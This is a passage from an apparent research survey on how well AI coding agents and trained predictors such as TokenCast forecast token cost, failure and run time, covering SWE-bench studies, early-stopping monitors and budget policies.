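All correct plans for a query return the same rows, so a planner can choose by cost alone. An agent's options also differ in how likely they are to work. Suppose one way to repair a program costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20 percent of the time, while another costs $3 and succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the agent can retry until it succeeds and the attempts are independent, the expected cost of a repair is $5 with the first and $3.33 with the second. An agent that compared only the cost per attempt would choose the first, which is more expensive on average.

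The planner also has a fixed set of operations. PostgreSQL has a few ways to read a table and three ways to join two tables, each with its own cost formula. An agent with a command line can write and run new programs, so no list made in advance can include the cost of everything it might do.

A database has statistics about the table it is about to read, but an agent's records describe other tasks, which may or may not resemble the new one. The agent can improve its estimate by checking some things first, such as the size of a file before opening it, but it cannot take a random sample of bugs it has not yet found.

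The most basic difference is that a traditional planner fixes the plan in advance and adds up its steps, while an agent has no such list at the start because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. With three plausible choices at each of twenty calls, there are about 3.5 billion possible runs. The shortcut that Selinger and colleagues used does not help much, because it works only when the order of earlier steps does not affect later ones. A language model reads its whole history at each call, so the order of earlier steps can change what it does next.

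Planners do handle one kind of search that ends when it succeeds. In another of the manual's examples, a query asks for any two rows that meet a pair of conditions. PostgreSQL estimated that 999 rows met one condition and that 10 of those also met the other, so finding two should require reading about 200 rows. The query actually read 289, which is reasonably close, and the forecast was possible because the database had an estimate of how many rows matched. The search was also limited to about a thousand rows at worst. The accounting agent had no estimate of its chance of success and no comparable limit on its search.

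Many databases can now reorder certain joins while a query runs, based on what they have found so far. They can also learn from past queries, but this can lead them to choose worse plans. Researchers discovered this problem in an IBM project called LEO and named it "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance". LEO replaced estimated row counts with the true ones from queries it had already run. Because the estimates tended to be too low, a plan the database had tried could now appear to cost more than untried plans, and the database could switch to one that was actually worse. An agent could make the same mistake halfway through a task. If it has learned that finishing its current approach will cost $3, and its forecasts for untried approaches are a third of their true cost, it will abandon the work for an alternative that it expects to cost $2 but that actually costs $6.

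## Predicting token use before a task starts

The simplest substitute for a database's stored statistics is to let the agent look at the task and ask it how many tokens it will use. Bai and colleagues tested this in April 2026, after recording coding agents' actual token use. The predictions were only loosely related to actual use and were usually too low.

### The experiment

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems reported on GitHub, each with the program's code and tests that check a repair. Eight models attempted each problem four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. All eight ran in the same agent software, OpenHands, which carried the full history forward unchanged, so the growth formula from the first section applies to whole runs.

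The researchers gave the same agents the same problems and tools, but told them to estimate how many tokens a complete repair would use without making the repair. An agent could search the code, read files and run the existing tests, but not change anything. It then had to report the input and output tokens it expected to use in each phase of work. Each model made three forecasts per problem. In principle an agent is well placed to make these forecasts, because the same model will make the decisions that determine how many tokens the repair uses.

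### What the runs cost

An average run used about 3,500 times as many tokens as answering a single question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) puts the average for this set of problems at around 4 million tokens.

Bai and colleagues broke down the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that rereading cached text was the largest expense in every phase of the work, from setup to the final summary. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, cites a similar result from another collection of agent runs, in which cached text made up about 59.5 percent of the estimated cost. But Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 on five problems from the same set and found that output made up 2.7 percent of the tokens but 51.1 percent of the cost.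 Those runs were fairly short, with medians of 12 to 38 calls, and Kimi K3 has its own prices. Whether input or output matters more to a forecast in dollars therefore depends on the model and the length of the run.

Spending more did not reliably produce more repairs. In their main comparison, Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost, and accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The study's project page, *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), instead describes a fall in accuracy at high cost, a pattern that appears in the paper when the runs are ranked by output tokens alone. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, which suggests that the agents were going back over the same work rather than reasoning more.

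The models also used more tokens when they failed. All eight solved 230 of the problems, and all eight failed on 100. On the problems none of them solved, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million extra. A forecaster therefore has to consider whether the agent will succeed and, if not, how long it will keep trying.

Human ratings of difficulty were only a rough guide to token use. Software developers had sorted the problems by how long a professional would need to solve them. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.32 between these ratings and the tokens used. Without ties, this would mean that the problem rated harder used more tokens in 66 percent of pairs. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average for problems rated at over an hour.

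### How much identical runs differ

The study's best-known figure, from its abstract and introduction, is that two runs of the same task can differ by a factor of 30. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, and Smékal both repeat it. But the study's chart of the variation shows that the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average.

Both figures can be right, because 30 is a maximum and 2 is an average. Eight models and 500 problems give 4,000 sets of four runs, and one extreme set is enough to produce the maximum. The variation seen in an average set would almost never produce a factor of 30, so the extreme cases probably involve something unusual, such as a run that ended almost at once or got stuck in a loop. Someone planning a budget can normally expect repeated runs to differ by about a factor of two, but the possibility of a factor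 of 30 is a reason to set a limit as well.

Three other groups repeated identical tasks. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this without agents. They sent competition mathematics problems to three models six times each and counted the tokens the models used for thinking. The last column of the table converts each result to a common measure. A factor of 1.4 means about two-thirds of runs cost between the typical amount divided by 1.4 and the typical amount multiplied by 1.4. Smékal reports this measure directly, and the other values are estimates that assume the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve.

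| Study | Models | Runs per task | Reported variation | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | eight models | 4 | most expensive run about 2 times the cheapest | about 1.4 |
| Smékal | Kimi K3 | 15 | factor of 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Trivedi and Schmitt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9.7% of runs more than 50% from the median | about 1.35 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | most expensive run 2.6 times the cheapest | about 1.4 |

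The agreement is surprisingly close for such different models and tasks, but the causes probably differ. In the mathematics test, all the variation came from the length of one reply. If each call in a twenty-call run varied independently by as much, the differences would largely cancel and the total would vary by only 6 or 7 percent. Agents' runs vary far more than that, presumably because an early choice, such as which file to open first, changes the steps that follow. Smékal's data fit this explanation. Across 2,390 successful runs, the correlation between the number of calls and the cost, both on logarithmic scales, was 0.953.

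Smékal also tried to reduce the variation by changing the instructions. Cutting a full task description down to a short user story raised the average cost by 29.7 percent, and by 115 percent on one task, but no version of the instructions noticeably changed how much repeated runs varied.

### What the agents forecast

The highest correlation between forecast and actual tokens was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. At that correlation, a linear fit to the forecasts explains about 15 percent of the variance in actual use. Kimi K2 had the best result for input tokens, at 0.38. Gemini 3 Pro was well behind the others on both.

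The developers' ratings may have predicted token use as well as any of the agents did. A tau of 0.32 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.48 for quantities that follow bell curves. The comparison is loose because token counts have a long upper tail and the ratings have only a few levels, but it suggests that inspecting the code gave the agents little advantage over a person's rough guess at the hours needed.

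Correlations from different studies are also hard to compare, because they depend on how the software counts tokens. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examines whether features of code can predict the token cost of reviewing it. In a pilot sample of 45 tasks, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.27 when researchers moved the model to servers that cached repeated text, although the model, instructions and tasks were the same.

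Every model in the study by Bai and colleagues underestimated its token use, most severely for input tokens. The predictions stayed within a narrow range even when actual use rose into the millions of tokens.

One possible cause is the worked example in the instructions, which a person wrote to show the agents how to forecast. Its forecast for a bug that affects a large program is 1.25 million input tokens, which is low for this set of problems. The example also does not fit the way an agent loop works. Its initial reading covers a main file of 2,000 tokens, at least eight files of 15,000 tokens each and 8,000 tokens of tests, or about 130,000 tokens. Every later call would have to reread all of that, but the example leaves only 790,000 input tokens for those calls, enough for about six. In six calls, the agent is supposed to run three kinds of tests, compare solutions, change every affected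 module over several rounds, and check the result. One run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the researchers traced in detail took 31 calls.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the example caused the poor forecasts by removing it. Most models then stopped following the instruction to forecast, so the test covers only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Their underestimates got worse, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The flawed example therefore helped these two models, but nobody has tested whether a correct one would help more.

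The cost of a forecast relative to the cost of the task varied widely by model. It was less than 6 percent for GPT-5.2, 32 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more than twice the cost of the task for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The extra exploration by those last two models did not make their forecasts the most accurate.

### Why input is harder to forecast than output

Output tokens grow in proportion to the number of calls, while input tokens grow roughly with the square of that number, as the growth formula in the first section shows. Misjudging the number of calls therefore causes a much larger error in the input forecast than in the output forecast.

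Most of the text that each call adds to the input comes from outside the model. An agent can partly control the length of its replies, but it cannot know how long an error message will be until a test fails.

The formula could also explain why the forecasts stayed in a narrow range. Suppose the agent in the first section's example knows exactly how many calls it will make but assumes that each will use 28,000 input tokens, the average for a call in a ten-call run.

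| Calls | Actual input tokens | Forecast at 28,000 per call | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 280,000 | 280,000 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 960,000 | 560,000 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 3,520,000 | 1,120,000 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 20,800,000 | 2,800,000 | 7.4 |

The error grows with the length of the run, so no single multiplier would correct it. If this is what the agents were doing, a simple remedy would be to ask them for the number of calls and the text each will add, and have ordinary software do the multiplication. The instructions told the agents to consider the number of tool calls, but the required answer did not include it. Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it cannot account for all of the error, because the forecasts for output were poor too.

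### Ignorance and chance

Some of the error in a forecast comes from not knowing enough about the task, and the rest comes from chance, which more knowledge would not remove. Chen and colleagues call the error from chance an irreducible noise floor. They argue that even a perfect forecaster would be wrong by at least 29 percent on average for the mathematics problems. That figure is slightly too high because 29 percent is the standard deviation, and for a bell curve the average error would be about 23 percent.

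Chance also sets a ceiling on correlation. Let B be the variance between the typical costs of different tasks, and W the variance between repeated runs of one task, both on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster that knew the typical cost of every task exactly would have a correlation with single runs of

√(B / (B + W)).

In Smékal's data, the median costs of the five tasks ranged from $0.11 to $1.16, which makes B about eleven times W and the ceiling about 0.96. Five tasks is a small sample, and a set of more similar tasks would have a lower ceiling. But chance alone could limit the correlation to 0.39 only if the variance between repeated runs of one task were more than five times the variance between tasks. The data from Bai and colleagues are far from that. Of their 500 problems, the one that used the most tokens used about 7 million more on average than the one that used the fewest. They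 also averaged the actual use over four runs, which removes three-quarters of the variance due to chance.

So most of the agents' error came from a lack of information. A single trial run can make a forecast much more accurate. Smékal built a simple statistical forecaster that learned from four tasks how the instructions and the amount of thinking affect cost, then applied it to a fifth. With no information about the fifth task, the correlation was 0.08 and the median error 161 percent. After one trial run costing 11 cents, the correlation was 0.72 and the median error 36 percent. Ten trial runs reduced the error only to 25 percent, which is roughly what chance alone would produce.

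The drawback is that a trial run requires doing the task, so the method suits work that recurs or that someone wants to repeat under more expensive settings. Other methods may face a similar difficulty, because an agent would have to do much of the search for a repair to predict precisely how long that search will take. When Smékal gave the agent the exact repair and asked it only to apply it, the run cost between 5 and 19 percent of the usual amount, so most of the money normally goes on finding and checking the repair.

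The cost of a single run would be uncertain even with perfect knowledge of the task, so a forecast should give a distribution. With the factor of 1.34 that Smékal measured, half of all runs would land within about 20 percent of the typical cost, and one in ten would exceed it by 46 percent or more. For a task that typically costs $0.80, the best possible 80 percent interval would run from about $0.55 to $1.16. That interval would get only 0.23 on the tightness score that Lin and colleagues use, for a run of typical cost, so a low tightness score doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad.

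### Newer models and other kinds of work

The agents in the April study also stated their confidence, but Bai and colleagues scored only the single estimates. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and an August 2026 version of Qwen3.8, and added searching for answers and reading long documents to the coding tasks. Before starting, the agents gave intervals with 90 percent confidence, but these contained the actual use only 52.7 percent of the time. On the coding problems, the average error of the five larger models was 15 to 22 percent smaller than that of a rule that always guesses the median of past tasks, so their estimates evidently reflected some information about the specific task, though not much.

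For non-coding questions answered without tools, Chen and colleagues predicted each question's cost from the costs of the five most similar past questions. This reduced the average error by 23 percent compared with always guessing the mean, a similarly modest gain. The method worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5, which they ran without extended thinking, and worst on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it explained less than 1 percent of the variance.

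Neither study of agents' own forecasts includes Claude Opus 5.5, and people now give agents larger tasks. In *PLE* (2026), a test of engineering design problems, Opus 5.5 used an average of 27 million tokens and 63 minutes per task, nearly seven times the tokens of the average task in the April study. Newer models may forecast better, but their runs are also longer, which makes the squared term in the formula matter more. Cost also depends on the software around the model. In *PLE*, the average cost per task ranged from $12.53 to $35.15 across five agent programs that all ran Opus 5.5, while scores differed by only about three percentage points. A model that forecasts well in one program could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost three in another.

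### Whether a coarse forecast is enough

Bai and colleagues concede that exact forecasts are out of reach but think coarse ones can already be used to warn users early or ask for their approval before an expensive run. This is true to a limited extent. Suppose a provider warns users about the 10 percent of tasks with the highest forecasts. If costs and forecasts follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.39, the warnings would catch about 26 percent of the most expensive tenth of tasks, compared with 10 percent if issued at random. About three out of four warnings would be false. If the correlation were 0.72, as it is after a trial run, the warnings would catch nearly half of the most expensive tenth.

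False warnings do little harm if they only lead to a question for the user. Missed tasks are the bigger problem, so warnings of this quality can supplement a limit but cannot replace one. The warning also has to depend on the forecast's rank, not its amount. If forecasts are a third of the true cost, a warning set at $10 won't appear until a task will cost $30.

Forecasting also costs money. Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts cost 32 percent as much as the task, so they would save money only if they led users to cancel work that makes up more than 32 percent of their spending. For GPT-5.2, that threshold is only 6 percent. An agent that went on to do the task could recover some of the expense by keeping what it had read, since setting up and exploring take about 40 percent of the calls in a normal run. The experiment didn't allow for this because the forecast and the repair were separate runs.

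Jiaxin Pei, one of the study's authors, told Smith that agents' inability to predict their costs is "the fundamental bottleneck for result-based pricing", in which a customer pays a fixed sum for a finished task. For a provider that sells thousands of tasks, random differences in cost can average out, and it can correct its average price from its own records. But if the provider cannot tell expensive tasks from cheap ones, customers who can will bring it the tasks it has priced too low.

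## Revising the estimate while the task runs

A forecast made before the first call can't use what the agent learns during the task. After ten calls, the record shows how long the files were, whether the first repair passed its tests and how many tokens the agent has used. In June 2026, Lin and colleagues tested whether language models can use such evidence to revise forecasts of their own runs. In September, Ouyang and colleagues tested TokenCast, a statistical model trained on records of past runs, on the same job. Its forecasts improved far more with this evidence than the language models' forecasts did.

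### Asking the model at every turn

Lin and colleagues recorded a complete run with no budget, then replayed it to the same model, stopping after every turn except the last. At each stop, the model received the history so far, the tokens used at each turn and a limit on the total. It had to give a lower and an upper bound on the tokens it still needed, or answer "impossible" if it could no longer succeed within the limit.

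Suppose a successful run used 400, 600, 500 and 700 new tokens in its four turns. After the second turn, the correct estimate of the tokens remaining is 500 + 700 = 1,200. An interval of 900 to 1,300 contains that number and scores 1 − 400/1,200 = 0.67 on the tightness measure from the first section.

In the replay, the forecasts can't influence the run, and the tokens used to make them are left out of the totals. A live agent's forecasts would add to its token total and might lead it to change course.

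The researchers scored three abilities:

- **Feasibility.** This score covers both answers, "feasible" (any interval) and "impossible". For each answer, it combines the share of times the model was right to give it with the share of the relevant cases it caught, and then averages the two results.
- **Failure detection.** This is the same calculation for "impossible" alone.
- **Interval quality.** This is the tightness score, applied only to runs that succeeded. An answer of "impossible" scores zero.

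Three of the test environments had token budgets. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make it unsolvable. Search-R1 consists of questions that require several document searches, and SWE-bench consists of software repairs. Five models each made 128 runs on Sokoban, 128 on Search-R1, and 64 on SWE-bench.

### Skill at the task and skill at forecasting

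The table gives the share of tasks each model solved and the share of its intervals that contained the true remaining cost.

| Model | Sokoban: solved | Sokoban: intervals correct | Search-R1: solved | Search-R1: intervals correct | SWE-bench: solved | SWE-bench: intervals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 46% | 76% | 23% | 72% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 45% | 71% | 37% | 69% | 22% |
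| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 9% | 54% | 21% | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 35% | 36% | 68% | 21% | 58% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 11% | 35% | 0% | 33% | 7% |

The models were instructed to give intervals that contain the true cost, but in all three environments, fewer than half of each model's intervals did. The model that solved the most tasks was often not the best forecaster. On SWE-bench, Opus solved the most tasks, but Gemini had the best feasibility score and GPT-5.2's intervals contained the true cost most often.

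Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and correct intervals, although elsewhere they give the same figure for success and feasibility. Across the fifteen pairs in the table, the correlation is 0.44, but it comes entirely from Qwen3-235B, which is poor at both. Among the other four models, it is −0.06. A very weak model will probably forecast badly, but above that level task success is almost useless for predicting how well a model forecasts.

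The feasibility scores were also low. A model that always gives an interval instead of answering "impossible" can't score above 50 percent, and eleven of the fifteen scores were below that. On Search-R1, three models correctly identified no failures.

### Optimism and late alarms

Intervals that missed the true value were more often too low than too high, for every model, in every environment and at every stage of the run. The growing amount of text that models reread cannot explain this optimism, because Lin and colleagues counted only the new tokens at each turn. They attribute it to overconfidence and say that weaker models are more optimistic, but Gemini was one of the two most optimistic models and tied for second place on SWE-bench.

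Seeing more of the run improved some models' estimates but made others worse. In nine of the fifteen pairs, the feasibility score over all turns was higher than the score for the first turn alone, and the average gain was 3.5 percentage points. Gemini gained 21.9 points on Sokoban, while Qwen3-235B lost 12.5 on SWE-bench. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident about success as they worked through multi-step tasks.

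In failed runs, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of their tokens. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when the answer may require little judgment. For example, if a model playing Sokoban has 100 of its 2,500 tokens left and two boxes still to place, the token count alone is enough to predict that it will not finish.

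### What early stopping would save

Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of having software stop each recorded run at the first "impossible". Across all environments, this would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The simulated warehouse mentioned in the first section raised the overall savings and produced 545 of the 562 false alarms. The table shows the token tasks separately.

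| Model | Sokoban | Search-R1 | SWE-bench | All environments, including the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 4% | 29% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 0% | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 31% | 0% | 20% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 13% | 19% | 7% | 39% |

Search-R1 runs were mostly too short for an alarm to save much. The SWE-bench result is the most encouraging because the models raised no false alarms in 2,560 sampled forecasts, but it is based on only 18 to 40 failed runs per model.

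These percentages apply only to failed runs. Gemini failed 20 of its 64 SWE-bench tasks, so if failed and successful runs used the same number of tokens, early stopping would have saved about 16 percent of all tokens. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a small trained monitor saved a similar share, 14.6 to 20.4 percent, while stopping about 5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded.

Lin and colleagues count false alarms per forecast, but one false alarm is enough to end a run. GPT-5.2 raised seven false alarms in 661 Sokoban forecasts, a rate of about 1 percent. It solved only 45 puzzles, so those seven could have ended as many as 16 percent of its successful runs. The risk increases with the length of the run. If every forecast independently had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a 60-turn run that would have succeeded would have a 45 percent chance of ending too soon.

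### The cost of asking

The replay also treats the forecasts as free. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, charged for them. From the fifth step of a coding run, and at every third step after that, a language model read the last three steps and estimated the probability that the run would fail. Software stopped the run if the estimate was above a threshold. This lowers the cost per solved task only if

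g > m + r,

where g is the share of the running cost that stopping avoids, m is the cost of the checks as a share of the original running cost, and r is the share of successful runs stopped by mistake.

GPT-5.6 Luna completed 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for $28.44. When the larger GPT-5.6 Sol monitored those runs, its checks alone cost $33.20. Luna was cheaper when it monitored its own runs, but it still raised the cost per solved task by 8.4 percent. Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling failing runs from successful ones. When it monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6, it saved 16.0 percent of the running cost, but its checks added 44.9 percent.

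But on SWE-bench Pro, where tasks cost more to run, all three Claude models that monitored Sonnet 4.6 lowered the cost per solved task by 17 to 29 percent.

Liang and colleagues also trained small models on past runs labelled with their outcomes. Using five of them together to monitor Luna's 425 runs cost $0.44. They lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5 percent and preserved 99 percent of the successes, but caught only 5 percent of the failures. On SWE-bench Pro, they cut Luna's cost per solved task by 24 percent by stopping far more runs, including 28 percent of those that would have succeeded. A user who needed those tasks done would have to pay to run them again.

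### A hard task or a bad run

A monitor may also appear to detect failing runs when it is only detecting hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempts two bugs ten times each, fixing one nine times and the other once. A monitor that ignores the runs and scores every attempt by its task's failure rate will rank a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one 90 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Within either task, it does no better than chance, because every attempt gets the same score.

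When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, early monitors ranked them correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time. Under a fixed token budget, stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when ranking accuracy reached about 84 to 93 percent. The savings in *StopLoss* are consistent with this, because giving up on hard tasks can lower the cost per solved task even if the monitor provides little information about the individual run.

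The model's internal activations might provide an earlier signal. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports using them to stop runs early, which cut generated tokens by 60.2 percent in one text environment with a target of letting 90 percent of successful runs finish. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested similar probes on coding runs, the probes were also weak, early in the run, at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Training may have the same limitation. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training an agent's stated confidence on actual outcomes helped it recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

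### Forecasting by segments

TokenCast forecasts the remaining cost instead of failure. It divides a run into segments of one or more consecutive calls and describes each segment with three numbers: the number of calls n, the growth of the context g, and a residual b. If the segment starts with a context of L tokens, its total cost in tokens is

C = nL + b.

The residual therefore contains the model's replies and the rereading of any text added within the segment. If segment B follows segment A, the joined segment's number of calls is the sum of the two, and so is its context growth. Its residual is

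b_A + b_B + n_B g_A.

The extra term n_B g_A is there because every call in B rereads the text that A added.

The agent from the first section provides a check. Its context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 4,000 with each call. Suppose 1,000 of those 4,000 tokens are the model's output.

| Segment | Starting context | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total | (n, g, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
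| A: calls 1–3 | 10k | 10k + 14k + 18k | 3k | 45k | (3, 12k, 15k) |
| B: calls 4–5 | 22k | 22k + 26k | 2k | 50k | (2, 8k, 6k) |
| A and B joined | 10k | 90k | 5k | 95k | (5, 20k, 45k) |

The joined residual is 15k + 6k + 2 × 12k = 45k, and the total is 5 × 10k + 45k = 95k, which matches the sum of the two segments.

Under the rule, an early mistake also grows with each later call. If A adds 12,000 tokens but the forecaster expected 6,000, the estimate for the next two calls will be 12,000 tokens too low in total. If forty calls follow, the shortfall is 240,000.

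One recorded run shows how much a few extra calls can cost. The model Qwen3.8-27B was answering a question about a long document, and its first call read 129,714 tokens. It worked out its answer in that call but failed to save it, because a file with the same name already existed. It then spent five more calls inspecting the file, replacing it and checking the result. The run cost

6 × 129,714 + 9,181 = 787,465 tokens,

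and the five calls after the answer accounted for 83 percent of it. TokenCast had forecast 526,000 tokens at the start and raised this to 835,000 after the failed save. Nothing in the question could have revealed that problem in advance.

### How TokenCast makes its forecasts

TokenCast uses a standard method that combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. It forecasts the remaining total directly. It also predicts the three numbers for the next segment and for everything after that segment, then joins them with the rule above to get a second forecast. A final model combines the two forecasts. After a completed call, the most useful inputs include the size of the last request, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls since the agent last made progress.

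None of this requires another call to a language model. Updating the forecast after every call took a total of 33 milliseconds per coding run, and the median run lasted 129 seconds.

Ouyang and colleagues trained and tested the system on 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks in two agent programs. The tasks covered coding, searching, knowledge questions and long documents. The researchers never tested the predictor on a task it had seen in training.

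They compared TokenCast with the agents' own forecasts and with TRAIL, EGTP and TIE, three methods for predicting the length of a single reply. The table gives TokenCast's average reduction in error compared with the best alternative for each model and set of tasks.

| When the forecast is made | What it covers | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task starts | the whole run | −2.2% |
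| Before a call | that call | 1.9% |
| During a call | that call | 30.4% |
| After a completed call | the rest of the run | 27.8% |

Before the task starts, TokenCast shows no improvement on average and does slightly worse than the best competing method. Its advantage comes from evidence gathered during the run. The improvement during a call is large in percentage terms but hardly matters for a budget, because the input length is already known. For GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, TokenCast reduced the error from 75 tokens to 39, in calls that averaged about 20,000 tokens.

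The 27.8 percent gain after completed calls matters much more, though it was measured against fairly weak methods. The three reply-length methods were not designed to forecast whole runs, and in these tests they read fewer than 2,000 tokens of the record at a time.

### What the run's evidence is worth

The agents' own forecasts are a better test, because the agents could use the record of the run. For SWE-bench Verified, the next table compares both methods with a rule that always predicts the median of past runs. This rule is very crude once some calls are complete, because it predicts the same remaining cost whether a run has just begun or is nearly over.

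| Model | Agent's own forecast: before the start | Agent's own forecast: after completed calls | TokenCast: before the start | TokenCast: after completed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 3% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19% | 8% | 12% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 12% | 18% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16% | 11% | 8% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22% | 13% | 32% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 2% | 10% | 30% |

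Each figure is the reduction in average error relative to the median rule. For all six models, TokenCast's advantage over that rule grew once the run was under way, while the agents' advantage shrank. The agents' errors still fell in absolute terms, mainly because less of the run was left to forecast.

This result and the mixed results on feasibility from Lin and colleagues suggest that evidence from the run reliably helps a predictor trained on similar runs, but only sometimes improves a model's predictions about its own run. One possible reason is that the predictor was trained on the outcomes of thousands of runs. A language model can detect that a test has just failed, but it may lack data on how many more calls usually follow.

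TokenCast's intervals were also more reliable. On tasks with repeated runs, its 90 percent intervals contained the true token count 82.0 percent of the time before the start and 91.2 percent after completed calls. The agents' own intervals contained it about half the time before the start and 77.0 percent of the time after completed calls. Part of the difference arose because Ouyang and colleagues calibrated TokenCast's intervals on a separate set of tasks, which widened them, but did not calibrate the agents' intervals. After completed calls, TokenCast's intervals averaged 379,000 tokens wide, compared with 232,000 for the agents'.

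In one coding run by GPT-5.4, TokenCast first predicted 195,000 tokens, with an interval of 105,000 to 334,000. At the fourteenth call, an incompatible software library kept the agent from reproducing the bug, and the forecast rose to 282,000. One call later, the agent had found a workaround, and the forecast fell to 252,000, with a narrower interval of 212,000 to 299,000. The run used 243,000 tokens.

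### Stopping when the forecast exceeds the budget

A fixed cap stops an agent only after it has used its entire budget. A forecast can stop the run sooner, when the tokens already used plus the predicted remainder exceed the budget. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 coding runs by GPT-5.4 under seven budgets. On average, stopping runs based on TokenCast's forecasts used 21.3 percent fewer tokens than a fixed cap, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The reduction was 34.6 percent under the tightest budget and 7.8 percent under the loosest. A run could reach its end without solving the task, so the replay does not show how many successful repairs the policy would have prevented.

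The agent's own forecasts made the budget problem worse. Asking for them used an average of 166,000 tokens per run, bringing the total to 300,000, compared with 215,000 under the fixed cap. Fewer runs finished, too: 44 percent, compared with 60 percent under the cap. Caching would narrow the gap in dollar cost, since much of the text in each question repeats earlier text.

### When past runs are no guide

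TokenCast's advantage depends on having records of similar work. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on separate collections of runs from ten kinds of task, leaving one kind out of the training data each time. On the omitted kind, its error after completed calls was 47 percent larger than that of the agents' own forecasts. With 20 tasks of that kind added to the training data, its error was 15 percent smaller.

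TokenCast's forecasts were also less accurate when the software around the model changed between training and testing. When TokenCast was trained and tested on runs from the same agent program, OpenHands, its error after completed calls was 25 percent below that of the median rule. Training it on runs from the other program reduced that advantage to 4 percent on the same OpenHands runs. A company that updates its agent software may therefore have to collect new runs before it can trust the forecasts again.

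## Estimating how long a task will take

The same number of tokens can take longer to generate on one machine than on another. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-center processor, 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card and 8 seconds through a provider's service. The speed can also change while the text stays the same. OpenAI reports that switching one memory-management component made Codex respond 25 times faster in a test environment where it had been slow.

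A language model has no clock, so it can tell the time only if the time appears in its context. It could work out how long it has been writing from the number of tokens it has produced, as Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) note in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, but only if it had information about its own speed. This method can't measure time spent waiting for the user, because the model produces no tokens then.

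Tokens don't convert into minutes at a fixed rate, because the share of a run spent waiting varies widely. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed agents that built 11 features for a phone app in 14.6 hours, and the model was working for 26 percent of that time. In *Athanor* (2026), agents running AI training experiments spent 3.6 percent of their time reasoning and 87 percent waiting for jobs, and used no tokens while they waited. But when agents rebuilt programs from scratch, the model's thinking and writing took more than 80 percent of the time, according to *your agents are not time aware*, a post about early results from the AgentTime project described below.

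### Seconds mistaken for minutes

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a function or summarizing a text. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds.

| Model | Median estimate divided by actual time | Correlation with actual time | Counter-intuitive pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 | 2 of 11 |
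| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 | 6 of 11 |
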